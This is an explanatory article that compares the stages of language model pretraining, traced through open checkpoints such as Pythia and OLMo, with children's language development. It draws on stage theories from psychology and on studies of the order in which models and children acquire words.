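# Whether language model training resembles the stages of child development

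## Training runs, childhoods and what counts as a stage

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every word that might come next in a text. It begins with random weights, the adjustable numbers that determine what the network computes, and acquires its abilities over one long training run. Some abilities improve from the start, others only after billions more words, and a few appear within a short stretch of training. Children also acquire language in a fairly regular order, and psychologists have long argued over whether such an order counts as a series of stages. Researchers in linguistics, psychology and machine learning now ask whether language models learn in stages, and whether the order in which they learn is related to the order in which children do.

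The comparison is attractive partly because models are easier to test than infants. Infants tire quickly and cannot report which of two sentences sounds wrong. Evanson, Lakretz and King point out in *Language acquisition* (2023) that a researcher can test a model at any moment of its training, with any number of sentences, without disturbing what it learns.

### Prediction, loss and checkpoints

Before training, software splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Language Model Behavior* (Chang and Bergen, 2023), a survey of more than 250 studies, gives the example of "This is preposterous!", which becomes six tokens because "preposterous" splits into three. The model uses the tokens so far to calculate the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. An algorithm called gradient descent then adjusts the model's weights slightly to make the actual next token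 more probable. Each adjustment, based on a batch of text, is called a training step. Pretraining, the long first phase, consists only of these steps. Post-training is everything after that, including reinforcement learning, and is meant to shape the model's behaviour and reasoning.

The surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. If a model gives "mat" a probability of 1/4 after "The cat sat on the", the surprisal of "mat" in base 2 is 2 bits. At a probability of 1/64 it would be 6 bits. The loss is the average surprisal over a body of text, so three tokens with surprisals of 1, 2 and 3 bits have a loss of 2 bits. A model that spreads its probability evenly over 50,000 tokens has a loss of about 15.6 bits. Training lowers the loss, quickly at first and then more and more slowly.

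Loss combines all of a model's prediction errors into one number, so a fall in loss does not show whether the model has improved at spelling, verb agreement or naming capitals. Researchers therefore also use narrower tests, such as minimal pairs. A minimal pair is two sentences that differ in one grammatical respect, such as "the boy eats" and "the boy eat". The tester adds up the log probabilities of the tokens in each sentence and counts the pair as correct if the grammatical sentence has the higher total. Guessing yields 50%. Because the test requires only prediction, it can be used on a half-trained network that could not answer a question.

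Tracking an ability over time requires checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at particular training steps. If a model scores 52% on a set of pairs at step 1,000 and 80% at step 10,000, it improved somewhere between those steps, and only checkpoints saved between them can narrow down when.

### The open models

Most developers release at most the finished model. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes 16 models that the research group EleutherAI built to fill this gap. They range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters (weights), and each has 154 checkpoints. EleutherAI saved one checkpoint before training, ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and the rest every 1,000 steps until the run ended at step 143,000. Each step covers 2,097,152 tokens, and a full run covers about 300 billion. Models of different sizes processed the same public text in the same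 order, so data order cannot explain differences between small and large models.

The original suite has only one run for each model, which cannot show whether learning would follow the same order in another run. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds 45 runs, with nine new random seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The seed determines the starting weights and which examples go into each batch. Learning phases occurred at about the same steps across seeds and sizes, with a first phase between steps 1,000 and 10,000. The exceptions were two runs of the 410-million-parameter model, which had sudden spikes in loss.

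The runs were more alike in timing than in the answers they produced. When van der Wal and colleagues compared differently seeded models' answers to multiple-choice questions, agreement peaked around step 1,000, at about 0.7 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It then fell to about 0.5 and stayed there, so the models still disagreed on many questions.

The Allen Institute for AI has extended this openness to larger and newer systems with its OLMo models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes models of 7 and 32 billion parameters, released with every checkpoint and all the training data. These models also have stages in a different sense, because their developers imposed them. Pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens was followed by a further 100 billion tokens rich in mathematics, code and question answering, then by long documents, and then by post-training.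 If arithmetic improves sharply when the mathematics-rich data is introduced, the change in data is enough to explain the improvement.

Current studies combine several of these families. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) uses nine models: three sizes of OLMo-2 up to 13 billion parameters, one OLMo-3 model, three Pythia models and two from LLM360, another open project. It examines about 20 checkpoints of each, covering up to the first trillion tokens of training. Much of the published evidence comes from models no larger than about 13 billion parameters. Any conclusions about the far larger commercial models, whose makers keep their checkpoints private, are extrapolations.

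### How a child's language grows, and how anyone knows

Infants learn to recognize patterns in speech before they can talk. According to Evanson and colleagues' summary, infants pick up the melody of their language during the first year, followed in the same year by its sound categories (such as the difference between "r" and "l" in English) and then some frequent words. Basic sentence structures such as "The boy sang" follow from about 12 months, questions from about 30 and nested clauses such as "The boy that I saw sang" from about 42. Twelve months is early for basic sentences, since many accounts put the first two-word combinations nearer to 18 or 24 months. Children reach these stages at different ages, but the order varies much less.

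Researchers build such timetables from three kinds of evidence. With babies, they track where the baby looks or how fast it sucks on a dummy, since both change when something surprises it. With toddlers, they mostly use a vocabulary checklist, the MacArthur-Bates Communicative Development Inventory (CDI), on which parents tick the words their child understands or says. Wordbank, an open database, pools tens of thousands of these forms in many languages. Researchers use it to calculate a word's age of acquisition, the age at which half of children produce it. The third kind of evidence is recordings of natural speech. The largest archive of transcripts, CHILDES, also includes child-directed speech, which is what adults say to young children.

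Each method of measuring what a child has learned misses something. Babies look towards a named object months before they can name it, so a looking test and a checklist give different ages for the same word. Recordings miss whatever the child had no occasion to say. For their comparison, Evanson and colleagues used Hebrew data from 54 children aged 18 to 71 months. In that data, a structure counted as learned if and only if it appeared in one speech sample, and the samples averaged 151 utterances. A child who can form a relative clause might easily produce 151 utterances at home without using one, so rare structures will tend to seem to be learned later than they are.

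### What psychologists have meant by a stage

In everyday use, a stage is whatever children tend to do at about a certain age. Developmental psychologists have usually meant a distinct form of development. LibreTexts' *Does Cognitive Development Progress Through Distinct Stages* contrasts a maple tree, which simply gets taller and thicker, with a ladybug, which changes rapidly from one distinct form to the next. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget thought that children's minds develop like the ladybug. He held that every child passes through sensorimotor, preoperational, concrete-operational and formal-operational stages, with the third beginning at about age 6 or 7 and the fourth at about 11 or 12.

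His best-known demonstration concerns conservation, the understanding that the amount of something stays the same when its shape changes. An experimenter pours the liquid from one of two identical glasses into a narrower glass. Younger children judge that the narrow glass, with its higher level, holds more, while older children recognize that the amount hasn't changed.

Piaget held that the stages come in a fixed order but not at fixed ages. In his view, children in New Guinea might grasp a piece of geometry much earlier or later than children in Geneva, but both would have to grasp the same earlier ideas first. Experience does affect the timing. According to a Penn State textbook, the children of Mexican potters understand much earlier than other children that reshaping clay leaves its amount unchanged. Piaget also held that each stage has its own structure, a reorganised way of thinking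 that appears in many tasks at once.

Brainerd (1978), in *The stage question in cognitive-developmental theory*, mainly criticized these two criteria, fixed order and structure. Brainerd argued that some fixed orders are built into the tests. Multiplication is repeated addition, so children in every culture will add before they multiply, and this would be true whatever minds were like. Brainerd called this a measurement sequence and thought many of Piaget's sequences were of this type.

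The complaint about structure was that explanations based on it were circular. Piaget explained why adolescents can solve a puzzle about a snail crawling along a moving board by crediting them with a small algebraic system. But the algebra describes the puzzle, so it can explain a child's success only if the structure can be detected by some means other than that success. The psychoanalytic claim that a baby sucks his thumb because he is in the oral stage is circular in the same way. Brainerd's example of a stage that does explain something came from salamander embryos, where anatomists can observe the neural events behind each new movement separately from the movement.

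Both objections apply to language models, but not equally. Almost any learner will do well on single steps before it does well on problems that combine two of them, so this order alone is weak evidence of anything. Circularity is easier to avoid, because researchers can examine a network's internals at any checkpoint and look for the mechanism behind a behaviour, which Piaget could not do with a child. They have done this with induction heads, components that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict that whatever followed it then will follow again.

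### Jumps, two-peaked scores and hysteresis

How sudden must a change be to count as a transition between stages? Van der Maas and Molenaar (1995), in *Catastrophe analysis of discontinuous development*, developing an article of theirs from 1992, took an answer from catastrophe theory, the mathematics of smooth causes with abrupt effects. In their model a child's score X settles at a solution of

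X³ − aX − b = 0,

where a and b are causes that change smoothly. Take a = 3. For b below −2 or above 2 the equation has one solution. Between those values it has three, and the middle one is unstable, like a ball on a ridge. Now raise b slowly from a low value. X creeps up to −1 as b reaches 2, and there the low solution vanishes and X leaps to 2. Lower b again and X stays high until b has fallen all the way to −2, where it drops. The leap up and the drop down happen at different points, and this lag is hysteresis. If a is negative, the same sweep of b gives a smooth curve with no leap at all.

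For conservation, van der Maas and Molenaar proposed that the two causes are the pull of the misleading liquid level and the child's cognitive capacity. When both are strong, a child can be stably right or stably wrong. The theory predicts eight signs of such a transition, some of which are much stronger evidence than others.

| Sign | What an observer would see | Strength as evidence |
|---|---|---|
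| Sudden jump | A leap in the score while the causes change only slightly | Weak; a fast smooth rise looks similar |
| Bimodality | Scores that cluster around two values | Weak for the same reason |
| Inaccessibility | Almost no scores between the clusters | Stronger, but usually tested together with bimodality |
| Hysteresis | Jumps up and down at different points | Strong; specific to catastrophe models |
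| Divergence | Learners with nearly the same start and path who end up far apart | Strong; specific to catastrophe models |
| Anomalous variance | Wavering and odd intermediate strategies near the transition | Strong; rival models do not predict it |
| Divergence of linear response | Large swings after a small disturbance | Probably strong; untested in children's conservation |
| Critical slowing down | Slow recovery after a disturbance | Probably strong; untested in children's conservation |

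To look for the jump, van der Maas and Molenaar gave 101 pupils, aged 6 to 10 at the start, a computer version of the liquid task in 11 sessions over seven months. Of the 31 children who used both the wrong strategy and the right one at some point, 24 went from low to high scores between two consecutive sessions, within about three weeks. A step function fitted their scores far better than a straight line did. Van der Maas and Molenaar concede that a steep but continuous rise would look the same with sessions that far apart, although one child switched during a pause of roughly 30 seconds within a session.

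The evidence for hysteresis was weaker. An experimenter rolled a ball of clay into longer and longer sausages and then shortened them again, asking each time which piece was heavier. Only a few of the 65 children showed the lagged pattern. The best support for a real transition came from an intermediate error, in which some children answered "equal" to every item, even when the amounts differed. More than half of these cases came from the 31 children in transition, seven of whom made the error just before they began to answer correctly.

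### Siegler's overlapping waves

The American psychologist Robert Siegler rejected the staircase picture. He described development as "a gradual ebbing and flowing of the frequencies of alternative ways of thinking", a passage quoted in Time's *Learning Doesn't Progress the Way You Think It Does*. For example, to add 3 and 5, a child may guess, count everything from 1 to 8, count on from 3, count on from the larger number, or remember the answer. *Variability in Single Digit Addition Problem-Solving Speed Over Time* lists these methods in roughly the order children take them up, and notes that children commonly use a mix. Siegler found eight strategies among five-year-olds, and every child used more than one, sometimes on the same problem at different times, according to *Cognitive Development Is a Reconstruction Process that May Follow Different Pathways*.

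Averages make it hard to tell whether development follows a staircase or waves. Suppose that a hundred children each switch strategy overnight, but on different nights spread over two years. The class average rises smoothly, even though each child changed abruptly. Boom warns more generally in *A new visualization and conceptualization of categorical longitudinal development* (2015) that a group trend need not have the shape of any individual's development. Language model benchmarks have the same problem, because a score averaged over a thousand questions can rise gradually while answers to individual questions flip from wrong to right.

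Opinion in psychology has moved towards Siegler's view. *Evidence for an inhibitory-control theory of the reasoning brain* treats overlapping waves as the replacement for Piaget's discrete stages, and *Beyond Structure and Change*, with data on children of about 5 to 12, finds more support for overlap and shifting dominance than for a succession of isolated stages. The conservation jumps can still occur on this view, because a child can have several strategies available and switch abruptly from relying on one to relying on another. A few of the children in transition also slid back or tried rare strategies on the way. Whether development looks like steps or waves seems to depend partly on the task and partly on how often researchers observe the children.

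### Six tests

"Stage" therefore bundles together several claims that can be true or false independently. For language models they come apart into six tests.

1. The order is the same in every learner. Models with other seeds, sizes and training texts should acquire the abilities in the same sequence, and the sequence should not follow merely from how the tests are built.
2. Later abilities wait for earlier ones. Evanson and colleagues call learning sequential if a harder skill starts to improve only once an easier one is in place, and parallel if all skills improve from the beginning at different speeds.
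3. Change is abrupt. A steep curve is the minimum; two-peaked scores across runs, or hysteresis, would be better evidence.
4. Internal organisation changes. Something inside the network should rearrange itself at the time when behaviour changes, and researchers should be able to measure it separately from the behaviour.
5. The order matches children's, on abilities that both learners really have in common.
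6. The cause is shared. Two learners can follow the same order for unrelated reasons, for instance because one meets simple sentences more often and the other has a short memory.

A model's training could meet the criteria of fixed order and abrupt change without resembling child development. A model could also learn skills in the same order as children without going through stages, if all the skills improved in parallel and the easy ones were mastered first.

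Researchers often record only the step at which a skill crosses a threshold, which can hide whether skills were learned in sequence or in parallel, because both can produce the same crossing times. The order of skills also depends on the threshold chosen. To rank skills within a model, Evanson and colleagues took the step at which each skill reached 90% of its own final accuracy; to compare models with children, they counted a skill as learned above 55% correct. A skill that rises early and then improves slowly counts as early under the 55% rule and late under the 90% rule. Researchers need the whole learning curve, from the first steps on, to tell whether one skill began to improve only after another was learned.

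### Setting steps beside ages

No agreed rule converts training steps into months of life. Matching them by the amount of language received, the obvious candidate, works badly. La Fiandra, Fernandez Echeverri and colleagues note in *Large Language Models and Children Have Different Learning Trajectories in Determiner Acquisition* that a child hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of 12, while models train on billions to trillions. A full Pythia run is equivalent to some 3,000 such childhoods, and the pretraining of Olmo 3 to as many as 59,000. A Pythia model has received as much language as a twelve-year-old by about step 48 of 143,000. Tokens are a little shorter than words, but the difference hardly matters at this scale. At step 128, the smallest Pythia model has received more than twice as much language as a twelve-year-old, yet it still answers a parent's remark with strings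 of "and the the the".

Other ways of converting training progress into a child's age work little better. The halfway point of training doesn't correspond to the halfway point of childhood, because the developer decides how long a run lasts. Matching a model to a child on one ability, such as vocabulary size, is workable, but using another ability would give a different match. How sudden an improvement looks also depends on the scale of the graph. The stretch from step 1,000 to step 10,000 takes up about 6% of a Pythia run on an ordinary scale and about 19% on a logarithmic one, so the same improvement can look abrupt on the first and gradual on the second. Such changes of scale can preserve the order in which abilities appear, but not how fast they develop or the ages they correspond to.

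Children hear speech while they see, touch and want things, and their brains mature as they learn, whereas a model has all its weights from the first step of training. If children and models learn things in a different order, any of these differences might be the cause, as might the difference in how many words they learn from.

Comparing models with children also requires a linking hypothesis, which is an assumption that connects a quantity taken from a model with a measure of human behaviour, for example that a word with higher surprisal takes longer to read. In *The potential*, Shah and Varma (2025) review the common linking hypotheses and find weaknesses in each. Surprisal changes with how the text is framed. Measures of similarity between a model's internal representations are flawed because tokens do not correspond to human words. Asking the model directly is closest to what experimenters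 do with people, but small changes in wording can change the answer, and an early checkpoint cannot follow the instruction.

The study of articles by La Fiandra and colleagues shows how much a comparison can depend on the way checkpoints are matched to stages of childhood. They took recordings of four children from CHILDES, starting at 18 months, and counted how often each child used "the", used "a" or "an", or left out a required article. They then prompted 15 checkpoints of the 70-million-parameter Pythia model with 100 lines of a parent's speech and counted the articles in its replies. The children favoured "a" at first, while the model's first articles were all "the". However, the model's early "the" comes from repetitive strings at step 128, where La Fiandra and colleagues observe that it never uses an article appropriately, so this hardly counts as acquiring the definite article. The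 procedure also picked the single most probable token each time, which exaggerates any early preference. A fairer comparison might start at the first checkpoint that produces usable noun phrases, or compare the probabilities of "the" and "a" in sentences where only one of them fits.

Shah and Varma recommend several experiments, with different links, for each claimed parallel. They also caution that, whichever link is used, an apparent trajectory may reflect the order in which the training text happened to be presented. Researchers can check this with Pythia and OLMo, whose training text is public, by retraining the model on the same text in a different order.

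## The order in which words are learned

Vocabulary allows the most direct comparison between models and children. Wordbank lists the ages at which children learn several hundred words, and researchers can measure how much probability a model gives the same words at any checkpoint. Early in training, however, a model's predictions reflect little more than how common each word is.

### From single words to longer sequences

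The simplest way to predict the next word is to count how often words and word sequences occur in the training text. A 1-gram model gives every word a probability equal to its share of that text, regardless of context. A 2-gram model uses one preceding word, so it estimates the probability of "mat" after "the" by dividing the number of times "the mat" occurs by the number of times "the" occurs. A 5-gram model does the same with the four preceding words. Early in training, the predictions of neural language models closely resemble those of n-gram models, although neural models do not simply store such counts.

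In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) measured the resemblance in 1,418 checkpoints. They used Pythia models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, some GPT-2 models, and 18 small models they trained themselves. Some of these 18 were standard transformers, and the others used Mamba or RWKV, two architectures that keep a running summary of the text instead of consulting every earlier word. At each checkpoint they recorded the probability the model assigned to each of about 78,000 words in ordinary sentences that were absent from the training data, and compared it with the predictions of 1-gram to 5-gram models. In every model, the match with 1-grams peaked first, then 2-grams, and so on up to 5-grams. As the match with longer sequences rose, the match with shorter ones fell.

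Michaelov and colleagues tried to predict each model's log probabilities from a word's frequency, its 5-gram probability and its similarity in meaning to the words before it. The results fell into three phases. In the first, the weight of frequency climbed from about zero. In the second, it fell while the weight of the 5-gram probability rose. In the third, both levelled off. At the peak of the first phase, the three predictors explained between 86% and 98% of the variation. They explained at least half at every point after the first steps of training (up to step 128 in the smallest model). The unexplained part grew most in the largest models, which by then did better than small ones on standard benchmarks.

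The invented probabilities below show how the surprisal of "mat" in "The cat sat on the mat" would change as a model passed through these phases.

| Model's predictions resemble | Context that matters | Probability of "mat" | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance (untrained) | None | 1 in 30,000 | 14.9 bits |
| 1-grams | None | 1 in 100,000 | 16.6 bits |
| 2-grams | "the" | 1 in 10,000 | 13.3 bits |
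| 3-grams | "on the" | 1 in 500 | 9.0 bits |
| 5-grams | "cat sat on the" | 1 in 2 | 1.0 bit |

A language model's predictions of rare words get worse before they get better. An untrained model gives all words about the same probability, which is too high for a rare word, and training corrects this first. In *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, Chang and Bergen (2021) observed this with "lollipop", whose surprisal rose towards the value implied by its frequency, even though that value was worse than chance.

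The text that models generate goes through a similar progression. Chang, Tu and Bergen, in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, trained five GPT-2 models and had them complete sentences at various checkpoints. Before training, "This is" led to a jumble that included "liqueur", "Jakarta" and "jalapeno". At step 100, 99.8% of the tokens the models produced were "the", a comma or a full stop. By step 1,000 they were producing stock phrases, and 86.5% of completions contained "of the first". At step 10,000 one model wrote "This is a great way to make a difference in your life." The sampling favoured the most probable tokens, so the output at step 100 somewhat exaggerates how little the models had learned. A small Pythia model in La Fiandra and colleagues' study of articles also produced strings of "the", which fits this early phase.

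This order passes the first of the six tests, that every learner should follow the same sequence, about as clearly as anything in the field. Michaelov and colleagues trained three architectures in parallel, and from step 80 onwards the architectures' predictions correlated at 0.93 or higher. The timing of the phases varied more, and the amount of text did not explain the variation. Models that processed half a million tokens per step generally entered the phases in fewer steps than Pythia models that processed two million.

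But the order may reflect the task more than the learner. A five-word sequence can't be more common than the words in it, and is usually far rarer, so evidence about it takes longer to accumulate. This order is close to what Brainerd called a measurement sequence. Michaelov and colleagues themselves suggest that the prediction task may be the decisive cause of the phases.

Children also go through a one-word phase and then a two-word phase, but the resemblance is superficial. Their first words are "ball" and "mommy" rather than "the". They say one word at a time largely because their speech production is limited, whereas a model's context window stays the same length throughout training.

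When there is little training text, a model that only counts short word sequences can predict new text better than a neural network. In *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models*, Feng and Frank (2026) trained GPT-2 models on transcripts from BabyView, a collection of recordings from head-mounted cameras that children wore at home. A 5-gram model predicted new text better than a 92-million-parameter GPT-2 until the training set reached somewhere between 800,000 and 1.6 million words. With better training settings, GPT-2 overtook the 5-gram model at 400,000 to 800,000 words, the amount of speech a child hears in a month or two.

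### An age of acquisition for models

To compare models with children word by word, Chang and Bergen had to decide when a model has learned a word. They trained four models on books and Wikipedia. Two of them, GPT-2 and an older type of network called an LSTM, predicted each word from the words before it. The other two, BERT and a bidirectional LSTM, filled in a missing word from the text on both sides. Of the 651 words on the CDI checklist, 611 were single tokens. For each of these, Chang and Bergen calculated the average surprisal over up to 512 occurrences in text held back from training. They did this at about 200 points in training and fitted an S-shaped curve to these averages.

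The study defined a word's age of acquisition as the training step where the model's surprisal curve gets halfway from chance to the lowest surprisal it ever reached for that word. The LSTM's surprisal for the word "for" started at a chance level of 14.9 bits and fell to 4.4, so the word counted as learned at about 9.7 bits. The halfway mark imitates the 50% rule for children. Moving the cutoff anywhere between 10% and 90% changed almost none of the results.

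Chang and Bergen then asked which properties of a word predict when a learner acquires it. For the children, they used ages of acquisition from Wordbank and word frequencies from CHILDES.

| Property of the word | Effect in the models | Effect in children |
|---|---|---|
| More frequent | Earlier; explains 91–94% of the variation alone | Earlier; explains about 1% alone |
| More concrete | No significant effect | Earlier |
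| More letters | Earlier | Later |
| Occurs in longer sentences | Later, except in the one-directional LSTM | Later |
| Word class | Verbs and adjectives before nouns and function words in GPT-2 and the LSTM; no significant effect in the other two | Nouns first, then verbs and adjectives, function words last |
| All five together | 92–95% of the variation | 43% of the variation |

The only clear similarities between children and models are that both learn frequent words earlier and words from longer sentences later. Models also learn short words later, which is odd because a model has no information about how many letters a token contains. Chang and Bergen suspect this happens because short words tend to have more meanings. In children, this may be outweighed by short words being easier to hear and pronounce.

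The first words that all four models acquired include "a", "and", "of", "the" and "was". Among the last were "giraffe", "popsicle", "quack" and "yum". Children start with words such as "ball", "daddy", "moo" and "yum", while "if", "each" and "which" are among the last words on the checklist that they produce.

Part of this contrast comes from the training text. "Yum" is much rarer in Wikipedia than in conversation with toddlers, and the frequencies of checklist words in the two bodies of text correlate at only 0.78. The measures also differ. A parent ticks a word when the child says it, whereas a model gets credit for predicting the word where someone else wrote it. A child might understand "if" for months without needing to say it.

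Ficarra, Cotterell and Warstadt partly addressed both problems in *A Distributional Perspective on Word Learning in Neural Language Models* (2025). They trained GPT-2 models on three datasets, one consisting only of child-directed speech from CHILDES, and replaced the single measure of word knowledge with nine. Some of these test whether a model gives a word a low probability where it does not belong, since knowing a word includes knowing where not to use it. Others compare the model's probabilities with those of a much larger model. On all nine measures, the models' ages of acquisition correlated with children's at no more than 0.31, and many correlations were negative. Models trained on CHILDES were no closer to children than the others, although CHILDES was also the smallest dataset.

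Frequency was less dominant in this study. On the largest dataset, of about 600 million words, frequency alone explained 61% of the variation in the measure closest to Chang and Bergen's. In the models trained on CHILDES, it was not clearly a stronger predictor than the others. The figure of more than 90% therefore seems to depend on the amount of training data, and perhaps on how researchers define when a word is learned.

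### What the 1% figure hides

Within a word class, children tend to learn the words they hear more often earlier. Most of this effect disappears when an analysis pools all word classes, because children produce function words late even though these are extremely frequent, and they produce the much rarer concrete nouns early. "If", for example, is more frequent in CHILDES than 90% of the checklist words, yet it is among the last that children say.

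Among nouns alone, the effect of frequency is large. In *From Exposure to Expectation*, Portillo López (2026) found a correlation of −0.59 between frequency in child-directed speech and age of acquisition for 225 Spanish nouns. Frequency and word length together explained 37.5% of the variation in age of acquisition. Ficarra and colleagues' results for English are consistent with this. Frequency alone explained 0.4% of the variation in children's ages, but adding it to a regression with concreteness, word class, word length and sentence length raised the explained share from 36% to 42%.

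Frequency helps both learners, but a child's progress also depends on what a word refers to and whether the child has a reason to say it. A text-only model can learn only from patterns of words. Chang and Bergen also infer, with reasoning that seems sound, that children's advantage with concrete nouns probably comes from seeing and handling things, from social cues, or from concepts they already have. If concrete nouns were easier merely because they occur in more informative contexts, text-only models would learn them early too, and they don't.

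### Accelerating returns

Children's vocabularies grow slowly at first and then much faster, a pattern known as the vocabulary spurt. One explanation is that children learn each word once they have heard it enough times. Suppose that a child has heard ten easy words enough times by around 12 months and two hundred harder ones by around 20 months. The child's vocabulary will grow sharply at 20 months, even though each hearing contributes as much to learning as before. This explanation is simpler than attributing the spurt to a new ability, such as the insight that everything has a name.

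Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, asks whether the drops also get bigger. In Frank's model, the probability that child i produces word j depends on the child's ability θ and the word's difficulty δ:

P(i produces j) = exp(θᵢ − δⱼ) / (1 + exp(θᵢ − δⱼ))

When ability equals difficulty, the probability is one half. Ability grows with age t:

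θᵢ(t) = ξᵢ + κᵢ log(t/a₀) + log H

Here ξ is the child's baseline efficiency, a₀ is a reference age of 18 months, and H is the number of waking hours in a month, about 365. The important term is the exponent κ, which controls how fast evidence accumulates with age. Frank calls the model an accelerating accumulator.

Under these equations, the odds that a child produces a word grow in proportion to age raised to the power κ. A child who has a 10% chance of producing a certain word at 18 months will be a third older at 24 months. If κ is 1, the odds also grow by a third, and the chance rises to about 13%. If κ is 12, the odds grow about 32-fold and the chance rises to 78%. An hour of speech at 24 months adds as much to the odds as an hour at 18 months if κ is 1, and about 24 times as much if κ is 12.

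Frank fitted the model to repeated vocabulary checklists from 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months. The data came from three American English studies, one Norwegian and one Japanese, and every child had at least three checklists. The exponent ranged from 10.6 to 13.3 across the five datasets, and Frank estimates that 99.5% of children have a value above 1. Fixing it at 1 made the fit far worse. The model then estimated that children learn the English words at ages ranging from 5 to 254 months, which would mean learning some toddler vocabulary at about age 21. In a further test with 371 Norwegian children, including acceleration improved predictions of a later checklist for 92% of them when the model had five earlier checklists.

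For comparison, Frank trained GPT-2 models on 24 million words from CHILDES, roughly what a child hears by the age of three. The slope of each word's surprisal curve gives a comparable exponent, with a median of 1.16. These models made many passes through one dataset, which isn't how children encounter speech. Frank therefore also trained 180 models from scratch on samples ranging from half a million to 24 million words, with larger samples representing older children. Learning did not accelerate across these models either, nor in the four models of Chang and Bergen, whose published curves Frank reanalysed.

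The result agrees with what researchers already know about how loss falls with more data. In Frank's GPT-2 models, the average surprisal of checklist words after D words of training follows

L(D) = E + B/D^0.32

where B is a constant and E is the surprisal that no amount of data would remove. Each doubling of the data removes about a fifth of the surprisal above that floor, whether the doubling is from one million words to two or from ten million to twenty. Frank describes this as a constant proportional return. The equivalent quantity for individual children rises as they get older.

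Children's word learning may speed up for two main reasons. Their memory, attention and speed of recognizing words all improve over the first three years, so they can learn more from each sentence. They also use what they already know to learn more. A child who knows "cup" can guess that an unfamiliar word refers to the other object on the table. Changes in the speech children hear are a less likely cause, since the amount of speech per hour hardly changes over this period and presenting simpler text first has mostly failed to help language models.

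Frank names two limitations. First, the evidence comes from how well equations fit the data, and no experiment manipulates the supposed cause. Second, the data are parents' reports of what their children say, so part of the acceleration may come from children getting better at speaking rather than at learning words.

A third problem is that the exponent can be large even when every piece of evidence counts equally. Frank's formula assumes that the odds of producing a word rise in proportion to the evidence for it. Suppose instead that a word needs exactly 50 drops of equal size, which arrive at random but at a steady average rate. The chance that the bucket is full then climbs so steeply around the typical filling time that the slope corresponds to an exponent of about 11. Saying a word is an all-or-nothing outcome of this kind, whereas a model's surprisal is graded. Frank still obtained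 values of 6 to 10, before any correction, when he applied the models' curve-fitting method to the children's data, but using the same method does not remove this difference between the outcomes.

Frank's estimates of how often children hear each word before they say it are less vulnerable to this objection. Within each word class, children need fewer exposures for words that they learn later. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler can hear "ibex" a few times at the zoo and repeat it the next day. The choice of words on the checklist probably contributes to this trend, since a rare word can only be common in toddlers' vocabularies if they need few exposures to learn it. Children almost certainly become faster word learners, but it is much less certain how much faster they become, or whether the comparison with models should be 12 to 1.

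### Predicting children's ages from models

Even if models learn at a different pace from children, the order in which models learn words might still help predict the order in which children do. Several studies tested this in 2026, and the results were mostly negative.

Feng and Frank predicted children's ages of acquisition with a regression on word frequency, concreteness and word class, then added the order in which their child-scale models had learned the words. They compared the two regressions using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which falls as the fit improves and rises with each added predictor. They had decided in advance to count only a drop of more than 2 as an improvement, but the AIC rose by 0.66. With the other factors held constant, the correlation between the models' order and children's ages was only −0.085.

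Feng and Frank also ran the test on individual children, using 65 checklists from 20 children. A model trained on the speech in a child's own home was slightly better than a baseline at identifying which words that child could say. But a count of how often each word occurred was slightly better still, and once they took frequency into account, the model's contribution became negative.

Feng, Tan and Frank (2026), in *Baby Scale*, used an earlier release of the same recordings and measured how well models predicted each word in context, rather than when the models learned it. Children tended to learn words later if the models predicted them less well. However, replacing frequency with the models' surprisal in a regression did not improve its AIC, whether the models were trained on single families, on all the families together or on CHILDES.

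Portillo López found much the same result in Spanish with three larger models that other groups had trained on general text. Nouns with higher surprisal came later in children's vocabularies, with correlations between 0.14 and 0.31. But frequent words are also more predictable, and after accounting for frequency and word length, none of the six surprisal measures explained more than another 1.1% of the variation. Surprisal from one of the models did predict how long adults looked at words while reading, so the models weren't simply bad at Spanish.

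The best evidence on the other side is a 2023 study by Portelance and colleagues in five languages, which found that a model's surprisal improves predictions of when children acquire words. Ficarra and colleagues point out that this study took surprisal from fully trained models, while their own work and Chang and Bergen's used the point in training at which a model learned each word. In Chang and Bergen's models, the two measures correlated at about 0.9, but mostly because both depend on frequency. With frequency removed, the correlation was between 0.22 and 0.46. So a fully trained model's surprisal could contain information about how hard a word is for children even if the order in which the model learned words does not.

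The result may also depend on which words were tested. Portillo López tested only nouns, whose meanings a child can often work out by looking around. The meanings of verbs and function words depend more on the surrounding words, which is the kind of information that surprisal measures. A null result for nouns therefore doesn't show whether surprisal helps explain when children learn other words.

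### Models that see what children see

If text-only models learn words in the wrong order because they lack experience of the world, giving them some of that experience should help. Frank, Tan and colleagues tried this in *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences* (2026), using 2,441 hours of BabyView video from 48 children. They paired each utterance with the video frame recorded at the same moment. Training makes the model's numerical representations of words and images more similar when they occur together and less similar when they don't. A child could learn similarly by noticing that people tend to say "banana" when one is in sight.

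The models had to choose which of four pictures matched a word, for 60 common objects. The best model scored 81.6%, against 25% for guessing, but it had a large advantage because its visual system had been trained separately on about 1.7 billion internet images. When the researchers trained the visual system only on the children's video, the scores were far lower, though still above chance. Most speech was also of little use for learning the names of objects. Only about 10% of utterances were automatically rated as referring to something visible in the frame, and a model trained on those utterances alone scored 88.8%, higher than one trained on everything.

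Frank and colleagues then compared the models' scores with children's vocabularies by hours of experience, assuming 4,000 waking hours a year. The models began to match words with pictures after relatively little video and improved gradually. One-year-olds know few of these words, although they have already had more hours of experience than the entire dataset contains, but over the second year their knowledge grows much faster than the models' does. Children's scores also rose more steeply than the models' on a harder vocabulary test for children aged 5 to 12, on which the best model reached 48%. Visual experience of this kind is therefore not enough to produce the acceleration that Frank found in children.

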